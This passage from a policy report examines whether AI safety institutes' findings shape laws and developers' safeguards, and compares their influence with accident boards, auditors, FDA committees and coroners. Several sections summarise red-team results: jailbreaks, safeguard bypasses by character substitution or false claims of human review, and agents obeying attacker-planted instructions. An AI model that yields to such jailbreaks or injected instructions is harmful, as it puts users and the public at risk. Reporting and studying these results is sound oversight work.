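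Still, the report probably affected the outcome. The same senator sent the same governor two bills on the same subject a year apart, and the governor signed only the one that followed the study he had ordered. He might have signed it simply because it was much weaker, and Anthropic also supported it. But the report helped shape the weaker bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as an attempt to pursue the goals of direct regulation through disclosure, which is close to the "trust but verify" approach the experts had recommended. MultiState suggested that the report may have given Wiener "the green light".

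The person who would sign or veto the bill had asked for the experts' advice, an advantage that AI safety institutes rarely have. The experts also made policy recommendations, which UK AISI rarely does.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, for which UK AISI provides the secretariat, did reach the Californian legislators. It summarises research on the dangers of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the nearly 100 experts from 30 countries who work on it.

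The Assembly committee's staff relied on the January 2025 edition of the international report throughout their account of the risks. They used its three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. They also quoted its "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may act too early on weak evidence or wait until it is too late to prevent harm. The policy came from the experts' report, and the staff used the international report to help explain to legislators why they might need one.

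The law itself may show a trace of this. Its findings warn of catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Both categories match those in the international report, which also makes the slightly odd choice to treat loss of control as a malfunction. The wording may have reached the bill through the Californian experts or through ordinary discussion among researchers, so the match doesn't prove that anyone copied it from the report.

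Even if someone did, the effect on the law was small. A list of dangers in the findings gives a court some guidance about what legislators intended but creates no duty. SB 1047 had already addressed catastrophic harm before the January 2025 edition appeared. The international report therefore gave legislators clearer language and a respectable source for concerns they already had.

### What SB 53 leaves open to institutes

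Several provisions of SB 53 could give the work of UK AISI and CAISI more influence, although the bill's findings and main duties for developers name neither body.

A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set computing threshold, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". CAISI's guidance could be relevant here, especially if NIST turned it into a formal standard. But the law doesn't prescribe any standard, so a company could presumably comply by explaining that it had considered CAISI's guidance and adopted little of it. The company must follow its published framework, however, so any guidance it adopts there becomes binding on it.

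Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, including how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, so when OpenAI describes UK AISI's tests in one, it may be meeting a legal duty as well as crediting a partner. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that received a serious finding from an institute and then published a misleading account of the danger could face a penalty. The finding would remain non-binding, but it would limit what the company could lawfully tell the public.

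California's law also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as an alternative way to meet its incident-reporting requirements. The federal document must be at least as strict as California's rules and must address catastrophic risk. A future version of CAISI's key practices for handling incidents might qualify. The state's technology department must also consider federal and international guidance when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

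All of these provisions depend on later choices by companies or officials. They make it easier for an institute to influence what happens in California, but they aren't evidence that an institute influenced the law.

### New York and the European code

New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers of the most advanced models, and its history shows how advice can spread from one state to another. The legislature passed the bill on 12 June 2025, five days before the Californian experts published their final report, though a draft had been public since March. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The Californian report had some indirect influence on those amendments, but it did not lead New York to legislate.

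If one large state adopts an institute's method for measuring a danger, other states may copy the text, and companies may apply the method everywhere to avoid keeping several sets of procedures. This copying could make a single success very valuable to an institute, but it would spread a mistake just as easily.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code's safety rules while also leading the *International AI Safety Report*. Ideas probably passed between the two projects, giving work supported by UK AISI a route into European rules. But hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups also contributed to the code, and Bengio's role in both projects doesn't show which of the code's requirements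 came from the report.

The AI Act itself gives technical advice a more formal role. The Californian experts noted that its scientific panel can issue "qualified alerts" about models that may pose a risk to society, even if they fall below the act's computing threshold. The panel uses these alerts to tell the regulator that a particular model may need stricter rules. By contrast, the UK has no regulator to receive UK AISI's reports of dangerous capabilities.

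### Legislators in Washington and London

Companies and live demonstrations seem to have impressed Congress more than institutes' reports have. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on models with advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* called this one of the first such briefings for lawmakers. OpenAI said it had held several briefings with House and Senate committees that week.

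At a separate briefing, members of the committee saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger said, "What I just saw in there is very scary." Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". Both are Republicans, and the Republican president had spent the previous year dismantling AI safety rules.

UK AISI had announced almost two years earlier that basic jailbreaks worked on leading models, but these members reacted as if the problem were new to them. Watching a machine explain how to build a bomb is more memorable than reading that it can. Their reaction also suggests that publishing a result does little to reach legislators unless somebody brings it to them.

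It is less clear what their alarm led to. That June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, but either chamber could support it without accepting an institute's finding. A bipartisan draft released around the same time would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to Pillsbury. Concern in Washington could therefore weaken the state laws through which NIST and the Californian experts had gained influence.

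Britain is a clearer case of advice failing to produce a law. In July 2024 the new Labour government announced that it would seek to legislate on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, there was still no such law, and UK AISI had to rely on those developers' goodwill. During that time the institute reported a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested and a rapid rise in hacking ability, findings that were highly relevant to the case for legislation.

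Burnham cited the letter from the institute's directors when he called for a G-20 agreement, so ministers had not ignored the institute. But an international agreement would take much longer to negotiate than a British bill, and it would need the consent of the United States, whose companies build most of the models. The government may have feared that if it acted alone, those companies would withdraw the access they provide voluntarily. The institute's evidence about the danger, however good, couldn't settle whether Britain would gain or lose by regulating first.

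### Warnings about hacking

Public warnings may work better than advice on laws because people can act on them at once. If a hospital learns that AI can break into poorly defended networks, it can install software updates sooner, without waiting for OpenAI or Parliament to act.

UK AISI's report on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was partly a warning of this kind. By then, two companies' models had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network. The institute argued that hacking ability might be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, programming and working independently. If so, it could increase further quickly, even at companies that were not trying to improve it. That forecast held up well, as OpenAI's models were breaking into a much better defended network seven months later.

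Digital Watch reported that the institute also pointed readers to government work on managing vulnerabilities and preparing for a possible "vulnerability patch wave". This presumably means a period when AI finds so many flaws that organisations struggle to install all the fixes. A warning should lead to this kind of preparation, but the work was already under way when the institute published its GPT-5.5 evaluation, so that evaluation can't have started it. The evaluation of Mythos earlier that month might have, or officials might have reacted directly to Anthropic's announcement.

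Narayan later appealed to developers not to release systems they could not control. This is consistent with what UK AISI had been reporting about safeguards, though he could have made the appeal without any particular evaluation. Ministers also had private access to the institute's results. Their public statements may understate its influence, because officials can change their plans after a confidential briefing and never mention it.

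In the United States the change of policy was larger. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and his vice-president told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But by May 2026 the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributes the change to the models' ability to find security flaws, and says Mythos was the first model to cause panic.

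Anthropic had revealed that ability before UK AISI published its evaluation, but the institute may have made the news harder to dismiss. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to release may be advertising it, while a government tester has less reason to exaggerate. Axios also reported as fact that GPT-5.5 now matched Mythos, which UK AISI had found shortly before. That finding mattered because officials could not treat the danger as one company's problem. However, Axios does not say where the White House got its information, and OpenAI was also briefing officials.

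The executive order of 2 June shows what a government can do with such a warning. It let developers decide whether to share their models. But according to Pillsbury, it told the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, to issue binding directives to the people who defend government networks, to speed up defensive measures. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would check reported software flaws and decide which to repair first.

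The official response to Mythos gives some support to the view that advice works mainly through warnings. Within two months of the Mythos announcement, officials turned information about AI capabilities into binding instructions that would be useful whichever company built the next dangerous model. But the warning came mostly from the developers. An institute would deserve more of the credit if it published evidence of a danger that the developer had missed or played down, and officials then acted on it.

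### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI had a more obvious chance to influence government purchasing, because its duties include examining foreign models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were handling. Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

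Many government bodies had banned DeepSeek before CAISI published its evaluation. The US Navy told its personnel not to use it in January 2025, and the governor of Texas banned it from state devices the same month. Australia and New York State followed in February. By March, bureaus of the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, had told staff to keep it off government devices, and members of the House had introduced a bill to ban it across the federal government. The evaluation can't have caused any of these decisions, and agencies that had banned DeepSeek had little left to change in response to it.

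The evaluation may still matter to other buyers. Most early bans responded to fears that DeepSeek's app would send users' data to China. An organisation can avoid that problem by downloading the model and running it on its own computers. CAISI's findings gave such an organisation a separate reason for caution, since an agent that obeys an attacker's instructions is dangerous wherever it runs. CAISI later evaluated another downloadable Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. A purchasing rule that covered downloaded models and cited their resistance to attack would be much better evidence of CAISI's influence than another ban on the app.

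## Would the companies have made the changes anyway?

The bans on DeepSeek were easy to judge because they came months before CAISI published its evaluation. It is harder to judge whether an institute's report led a company to repair its AI product. Repairs usually follow the report, but the company may have already known about the flaw or might soon have heard about it from someone else.

People on all sides mostly accept that the 2025 repairs happened, but they disagree about how many the institutes caused. The repairs are the best evidence for the favourable view of the institutes' influence, but they would no longer support it if OpenAI and Anthropic would have fixed nearly everything without help. If the companies would have missed the flaws, then a small government team found dangers that some of the richest companies in the world had overlooked.

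### No public list of findings

An outsider can't calculate an uptake rate without a list of every finding, including the ones companies ignored. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes such a list.

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST wrote that the centre's agreements with developers support "driving voluntary product improvements", but it listed neither the evaluations nor any improvements. Only a few reports are public, such as those on OpenAI's o1 and on DeepSeek's models. So when OpenAI describes fixing two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, outsiders can't tell how many flaws CAISI had reported to American developers by then. It is hard to estimate that total from the number of evaluations, because one evaluation may produce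 no findings or dozens.

CAISI has since become more secretive. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported that the centre had been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports, according to ABC News. There was at least one exception in July, when the AI Security Institute posted a joint assessment with CAISI. It found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That result was favourable to American developers, so it doesn't show how they respond to criticism.

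The White House also kept its voluntary testing framework secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework calls for developers to respond to the testers' findings.

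### Companies tell most of the story

Most of what the public knows about repairs comes from the companies that made them, and those companies decide whether to credit an institute. They may give it too much credit, because praising a government partner is good publicity.

Companies also have reasons to give institutes too little credit. A company that credits an outsider with finding a serious flaw admits that its own staff missed it. Engineers may also rebuild a filter in response to an institute's report, customer complaints and their own test results, and a year later they might not know which of these prompted the work.

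### Successes are easier to find

Companies can publicise a flaw more safely once they have fixed it, so anyone who collects published cases will see companies acting on a very high share of the advice. A better method is to start with the institutes' findings and then look for a company response to each.

Stephen Casper and three colleagues did this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and private evaluators from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

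For 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a company had to describe a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. They also found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

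This is the closest anyone has come to publishing the share of reported flaws that companies act on, and it makes them look much less responsive than their own accounts do. But the share of flaws they fixed could be higher than 14 per cent, because the study counts a company as not having responded if it repaired a flaw quietly or announced the repair without naming the evaluator. The study also covers academics and private groups, many of whom don't have weekly meetings with a developer's engineers. And because it starts from published reports, it must miss many flaws that institutes reported privately, which may be the ones companies are most likely to fix.

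The figure could also overstate influence, because a company may credit an outside finding for a safeguard it had already planned.

### Other testers may find the same flaw

Developers test their own models far more than outsiders do. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* classes 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards as internal. There are few outside testers, the same ones work for several developers, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

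These numbers support both sides. A company that runs most of the tests has many chances to find a flaw before an institute does. But with so few outsiders looking, a flaw the company misses may well stay hidden until launch unless the institute finds it. The numbers are also counts of tests rather than flaws, so a single external test could have found more flaws than ten internal tests did.

Whether a company would have fixed a flaw anyway also depends on the type of flaw. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Anthropic's work with CAISI showed that an attacker could get past its safeguards by substituting characters, or by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic patched both weaknesses. Substituting characters is an old trick for getting past text filters, so another tester would probably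 have tried it soon. Anthropic was much less likely to find the universal jailbreak behind its redesign without help, because that jailbreak escaped the company's standard detection methods.

Many flaws would also come to light after release, when millions of people start using a model. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, although testers had already spent thousands of hours on the model. If an institute finds such a flaw first, the company may fix it only a few weeks sooner. That is still counterfactual influence, and it matters if a criminal would otherwise have used the flaw in those weeks.

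### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose an institute gives Larkfield, the imaginary developer, 20 findings about a new model, and Larkfield makes changes in response to 16. The institute has time to retest some of the changes and confirms that eight work. Larkfield's own engineers would have found and fixed four of those eight flaws before launch anyway.

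| What someone counts | Number | Share of the 20 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that led to a change | 16 | 80% |
| Verified fixes | 8 | 40% |
| Verified fixes that Larkfield would not otherwise have made before launch | 4 | 20% |

An official defending the institute's budget could point out that Larkfield acted on 80 per cent of its advice, while a critic could reply, just as truthfully, that the advice made a proven difference in 20 per cent of cases. If Larkfield published a blog post about five of its best repairs, someone who read only the post would see five successes and no failures.

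Even the 20 per cent figure is uncertain. Larkfield made eight more changes that the institute never retested. If all of them worked, and Larkfield would have missed half of the flaws they fixed, the advice would account for four more fixes, for a total of eight, or 40 per cent. If a private red team would have found one of the four flaws behind the 20 per cent figure in time, the proven share would fall to 15 per cent.

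None of these percentages measures severity. One of the four fixes might have stopped the model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the other 19 findings might all have been trivial. In that case, the institute would have been well worth its budget at an uptake rate of 5 per cent.

The bottom row of the table is also the hardest to fill in for a real company, because an institute can count its own retests but can't observe what the company's engineers would have done without its report.

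### Better evidence of cause

SecureWorld argues that people should judge CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release and how, rather than by the number of models it has evaluated. That is a sensible measure of importance, but it doesn't show who caused a change. Four other signs help show that.

A change that closely matches an institute's finding is better evidence of influence than a general improvement. If an institute reports a configuration error and the company corrects it, the report probably prompted the correction, whereas a safer model released six months later could have many other causes. A fix soon after the report also makes other explanations less likely, although companies fix many things in the weeks before a launch whether or not an institute is involved.

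An independent retest shows that the change worked, which rules out the possibility that the company only appeared to follow the advice. It doesn't show whether the company made the change because of the advice.

The best sign that an institute's advice influenced a company is an expensive change that the company had resisted. A company that argued against a measure, or had decided not to pay for it, has shown that it would not have adopted the measure on its own. If it does so after an institute's report, and nothing else has changed, the report almost certainly caused the change.

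The main cases score as follows.

| Case | Fits the finding | Close timing | Independent retest | Costly and resisted | Evidence that an institute's advice caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent fix | Yes | One business day | None reported | No | Strong |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Of the system as a whole | No | Moderate |
| Anthropic's redesign | Yes | Dates not published | No result published | Costly, but no sign of resistance | Strong |
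| GPT-5.5 safeguards | Yes | Yes | Attempted, but not of the final version | No | Moderate |
| GPT-5.6 safeguards | Yes | Yes | Found new jailbreaks each time | No | Moderate |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No known link | Within weeks | Not applicable | Costly, but no sign of resistance | Weak |
| Fable 5's new classifier | Yes, but Amazon's finding | Yes | By CAISI, according to Anthropic | Yes | Weak |

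The ChatGPT Agent fix gets a high grade because OpenAI had already released the product with the flaws, so its own checks had missed or underrated them. OpenAI then fixed them immediately after CAISI's report. Anthropic's redesign gets its grade mostly because the company said what prompted the expensive work. Dates for the jailbreak and the decision to redesign would make the case stronger.

OpenAI's biological safeguards and the two GPT-5 models get a lower grade because several groups were testing them at once. UK AISI very likely prompted OpenAI to fix the particular jailbreaks it reported. It is much less certain that the safeguards would have been noticeably weaker at launch without the institute.

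Fable 5's classifier is the only change that shows all four signs, but Anthropic made it under a government order and in response to Amazon's finding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the order as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. The centre's director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly knew what the model could do, and CAISI appears to have run its own tests only days before Anthropic switched the model off. Transformer judges that those tests had little influence on what happened.

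So none of these cases shows a company refusing to make an expensive change and then giving in to an institute without being ordered to. Such cases may exist but not be public. A company that lost an argument with UK AISI would have little reason to announce it, and the institute might keep quiet to protect the relationship.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

Because there is so little direct evidence, we can also look at how AI companies treat voluntary commitments in general, though this evidence is only indirect. In 2023, 15 companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The promises included red-teaming their models, sharing information about risks with governments, and protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

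In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 52 per cent on average, ranging from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34 per cent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, the promise closest to the institutes' own work.

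A company can score zero without breaking its promise. A company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it, and most of the promises didn't require companies to publish anything. High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such products received the points automatically.

Some results suggest that companies keep the promises that suit them. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know what the model can do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better from the start. If so, companies earned many of the good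 scores for things they would have done anyway.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing information with the government, because they signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. A company could fully comply with such an agreement without acting on any of the test results.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they acted differently because of it. The White House has not adopted that idea for its latest voluntary safety pact. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the pact, but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

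### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a later assessment that covers the period when the institutes had more access. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

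Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. No other company reached 1.5, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. These scores can't be compared with the percentages from the White House study, because the Index covers different companies and uses reviewers' judgement instead of a fixed list of yes-or-no answers.

One finding suggests that voluntary changes may not last. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. A company that withdraws its own promises under competitive pressure might also withdraw a safeguard added on an institute's advice. The existing record of repairs would not show such a reversal, because it mostly describes what companies did at one moment.

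The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Its indicator for outside testing before release measures whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model. As with the White House study, a company can score well by letting testers in, whatever it does with their results, and score badly even if it privately fixes everything they find. Neither assessment starts from a list of an AI safety institute's findings, so neither can show how often companies follow the institutes' advice, let alone what they would have done without it.

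According to the Index, OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished their safety tests. Those staff had an early chance to notice flaws that the testers later reported, and OpenAI presumably has records of what they noticed.

### Records that could settle the question

Software companies normally log each flaw with the date someone reported it, and these logs are the most valuable evidence that remains unpublished. If Larkfield's log contained 10 of the institute's 20 findings before the institute reported them, the institute wasn't the first to find those 10, although its report may have persuaded managers to deal with them sooner.

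For each finding, a useful disclosure would give the severity, the date of the institute's report, the date and nature of the company's response, the result of any retest, and whether the company already knew. The institute and the company could publish totals once the repairs were in place, without describing any working jailbreak. The totals would need to include the findings on which the company did nothing.

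Companies would be tempted to claim that they already knew about every flaw in an institute's report. To guard against this, a company could give an auditor a sealed list of known flaws before it receives the report, and the auditor could then compare the two.

Outside evaluators have begun to get the access this would require. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes arrangements in which evaluators can use a developer's internal systems, read its documents and talk to its staff, usually while working in its offices. METR, a private testing group, carried out the first such assessment of a leading developer's internal systems in March 2026. An evaluator with this access could read the log of flaws and ask engineers why they made a change.

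More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* in September 2026. They want embedded evaluators to control what they publish, to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and to take no payment that depends on their conclusions. They also want companies to let evaluators describe their disagreements with company employees. A record of these disagreements would be especially helpful for this question because it would show which changes a company had resisted.

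Researchers can't tell from a log what engineers would have found the following week, but they could estimate it by checking how often other testers who had not seen the institute's report found the same flaws before launch. If those testers rarely found them, the institute's work would be hard to replace. To judge whether the report changed a release decision, researchers could compare the decision with the launch plan from the day before the report arrived.

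## How often other advisory bodies' recommendations are adopted

AI safety institutes and the companies they advise don't publish the records needed to calculate how often the advice is adopted, but some older advisory bodies have kept such records for decades. These bodies investigate accidents, audit governments, review new drugs and examine deaths. Like the institutes, they can tell an organisation what is wrong but can't force it to change. Their records give a rough idea of how often people follow non-binding advice.

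### Accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It sends recommendations to regulators, companies, states and trade associations. Its staff follow up on each recommendation, and its board members decide whether the response is acceptable. The transportation secretary must respond within 90 days, but companies have no duty to respond.

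According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, an uptake rate of 90 per cent among closed recommendations. The rate was much lower for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft, with 9 acceptable and 6 unacceptable. Private companies and other recipients outside the federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard took acceptable action on 77 of 82.

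The 90 per cent leaves out recommendations that a recipient is resisting but the board keeps open in the hope that the recipient will change its mind. At the end of 2025, federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with responses the board considered unacceptable. The road safety regulator had 62 of these, the FAA 60 and the Federal Railroad Administration 38.

Counts by outsiders are less favorable. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* reports that journalists examined the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 and found that the NTSB had closed nearly a quarter because the FAA's response was unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), in the magazine Trains, reports that a journalism centre found the railroad regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. However,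 a replaced recommendation was not necessarily refused, since the NTSB's *Status definitions* allow it to replace an open recommendation with a more suitable one that contains the same essential elements.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) does similar work on fires, explosions and leaks at industrial plants. By August 2026 it had issued 1,054 recommendations and closed 927 of them, or 88 per cent, according to the CSB website. But the board also closes recommendations that the recipient has rejected or hasn't answered within 270 days, if it concludes that further persuasion would be useless.

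The CSB's older *Recommendations Statistics*, from January 2017, shows how much the uptake rate depends on which recommendations are counted. The board had then issued 788 recommendations and closed 599. In 523 cases the recipient had done what the board asked, found an acceptable alternative or gone further. In another 23 the recipient had refused or not responded, and the remaining 53 recommendations no longer applied or had been reconsidered or replaced. The uptake rate was therefore 66 per cent of all recommendations issued, 87 per cent of those closed, or 96 per cent of those closed if the last 53 are excluded.

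The CSB also occasionally surveys recipients of major closed recommendations to see whether they still comply, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*. This is useful because a company can reverse a change after the CSB closes the recommendation.

### Auditors and parliamentary committees

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and has the strictest counting rule of the six bodies. It counts a recommendation as implemented only after its staff confirm that the agency has fully carried it out and a senior executive reviews their decision. The law requires agencies to report what they have done in response to GAO's recommendations.

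By September 2025, recipients had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO made in the 2020 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. This was below GAO's target of 80 per cent but above the 70 per cent reported a year earlier. Some of the increase must come from GAO's decision to allow five years for implementation instead of four, which it made because it thought agencies were facing more complex problems.

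The UK government adopts a smaller share of the recommendations it receives from House of Commons select committees. These groups of MPs examine the work of government departments and publish recommendations, and the government has committed to replying within two months. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London studied the work of seven committees from 1997 to 2010. They found that the government accepted about 40 per cent of recommendations and implemented a similar share. About a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes succeeded.

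An MP on a select committee may belong to an opposition party and may recommend something mainly to start a public argument. GAO's auditors usually suggest ways for an agency to do its existing job better. Governments are therefore unlikely to accept both kinds of advice equally often.

### Drug advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. It can first consult a committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The FDA must tell the drug's maker what it has decided, but it doesn't have to follow the vote.

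*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 of 298 cases (88 per cent). A separate study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, found a match in 75 of 88 cases (85 per cent).

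The FDA was much more likely to follow a committee that favoured a new drug than one that opposed it. It approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that committees supported and withheld approval from 67 per cent of those they opposed. The best-known disagreement was over Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's treatment. Ten of the 11 committee members voted against it, but the FDA approved it in June 2021 and several members resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

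The FDA's agreement with a committee's vote doesn't prove that the vote influenced it. Daval and colleagues point out that the experts may have persuaded the FDA, correctly predicted what it would do anyway, or sat on a committee that officials had arranged to favour their preferred answer. Six drugs offer better evidence, because a committee voted against approving each one, a later meeting voted in favour, and the FDA approved it after the second vote. The agency may have been waiting for new data rather than for the committee, but it at least consulted its advisers again before approving the drugs.

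The FDA has since followed its committees' votes less often. It went against three of seven votes in 2025, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Jefferies had found disagreement in only 16 per cent of cases from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a new rate, but the small number is also a sign of the committees' declining influence. The agency held no committee meetings in the nine months before 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

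### Coroners

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. A coroner who finds a risk that could kill someone else must by law report it to whoever might be able to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

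*Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* explains that coroners' reports are not recommendations, although people often call them that. Coroners have a duty to raise a concern, but not to say how to fix it, so their reports are closer to UK AISI's findings than to recommendations.

Nobody knows how often recipients make a change. According to a summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning, there is no official check on whether any action follows, and a coroner can't demand a progress report. Estimates exist for how often recipients reply, but they vary widely.

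Coroners issued 654 Prevention of Future Death reports in 2025, according to *Coroners statistics 2025*. The Chief Coroner publishes the names of organisations that fail to answer. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 21 reports with missing replies due in the year to 12 December 2025, which suggests that recipients answered about 97 per cent of reports. It lists three for the first half of 2026.

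Researchers who searched the published replies found far fewer. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found no response to 28 per cent of reports and only partial responses to another 14 per cent. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on mental health cases, found response rates as low as 58 per cent. Most of this research covers years before the Chief Coroner began naming organisations. Some replies may also not have been published, as *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* acknowledges.

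A reply to a coroner counts as a response even if it says little. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* describes a study of 210 replies about mental health deaths between 2010 and 2020. Some organisations gave generic answers that ignored the coroner's concerns. Others cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or blamed somebody else.

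### The rates side by side

| Body | Uptake rate | Period | What counted | Who judged | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 90% of closed recommendations | 2025 | Action that the board found acceptable | The board | Transportation secretary, within 90 days |
| GAO | 77% of recommendations issued | Issued in fiscal 2020, checked in 2025 | Full implementation only | GAO staff | Federal agencies |
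| CSB | 66% of recommendations issued | Up to January 2017 | Action as asked, an acceptable alternative, or more | The board | Environmental and labour regulators, within 180 days |
| FDA committees | 88% of votes | 2010–2021, checked in 2022 | FDA decision matched the majority vote | Outside researchers | FDA must tell the drug's maker its decision |
| Coroners | Unknown; about 97% of reports answered | 2025 | A reply, whatever it says | Coroners' offices | All recipients, within 56 days |
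| Select committees | About 40% of recommendations | 1997–2010 | Acceptance by the government; a similar share implemented | Outside researchers | None in law; two months by convention |

The adoption rates for the NTSB and a select committee have different denominators, and the two bodies ask for different things, so the rates don't show that the NTSB is more than twice as persuasive.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

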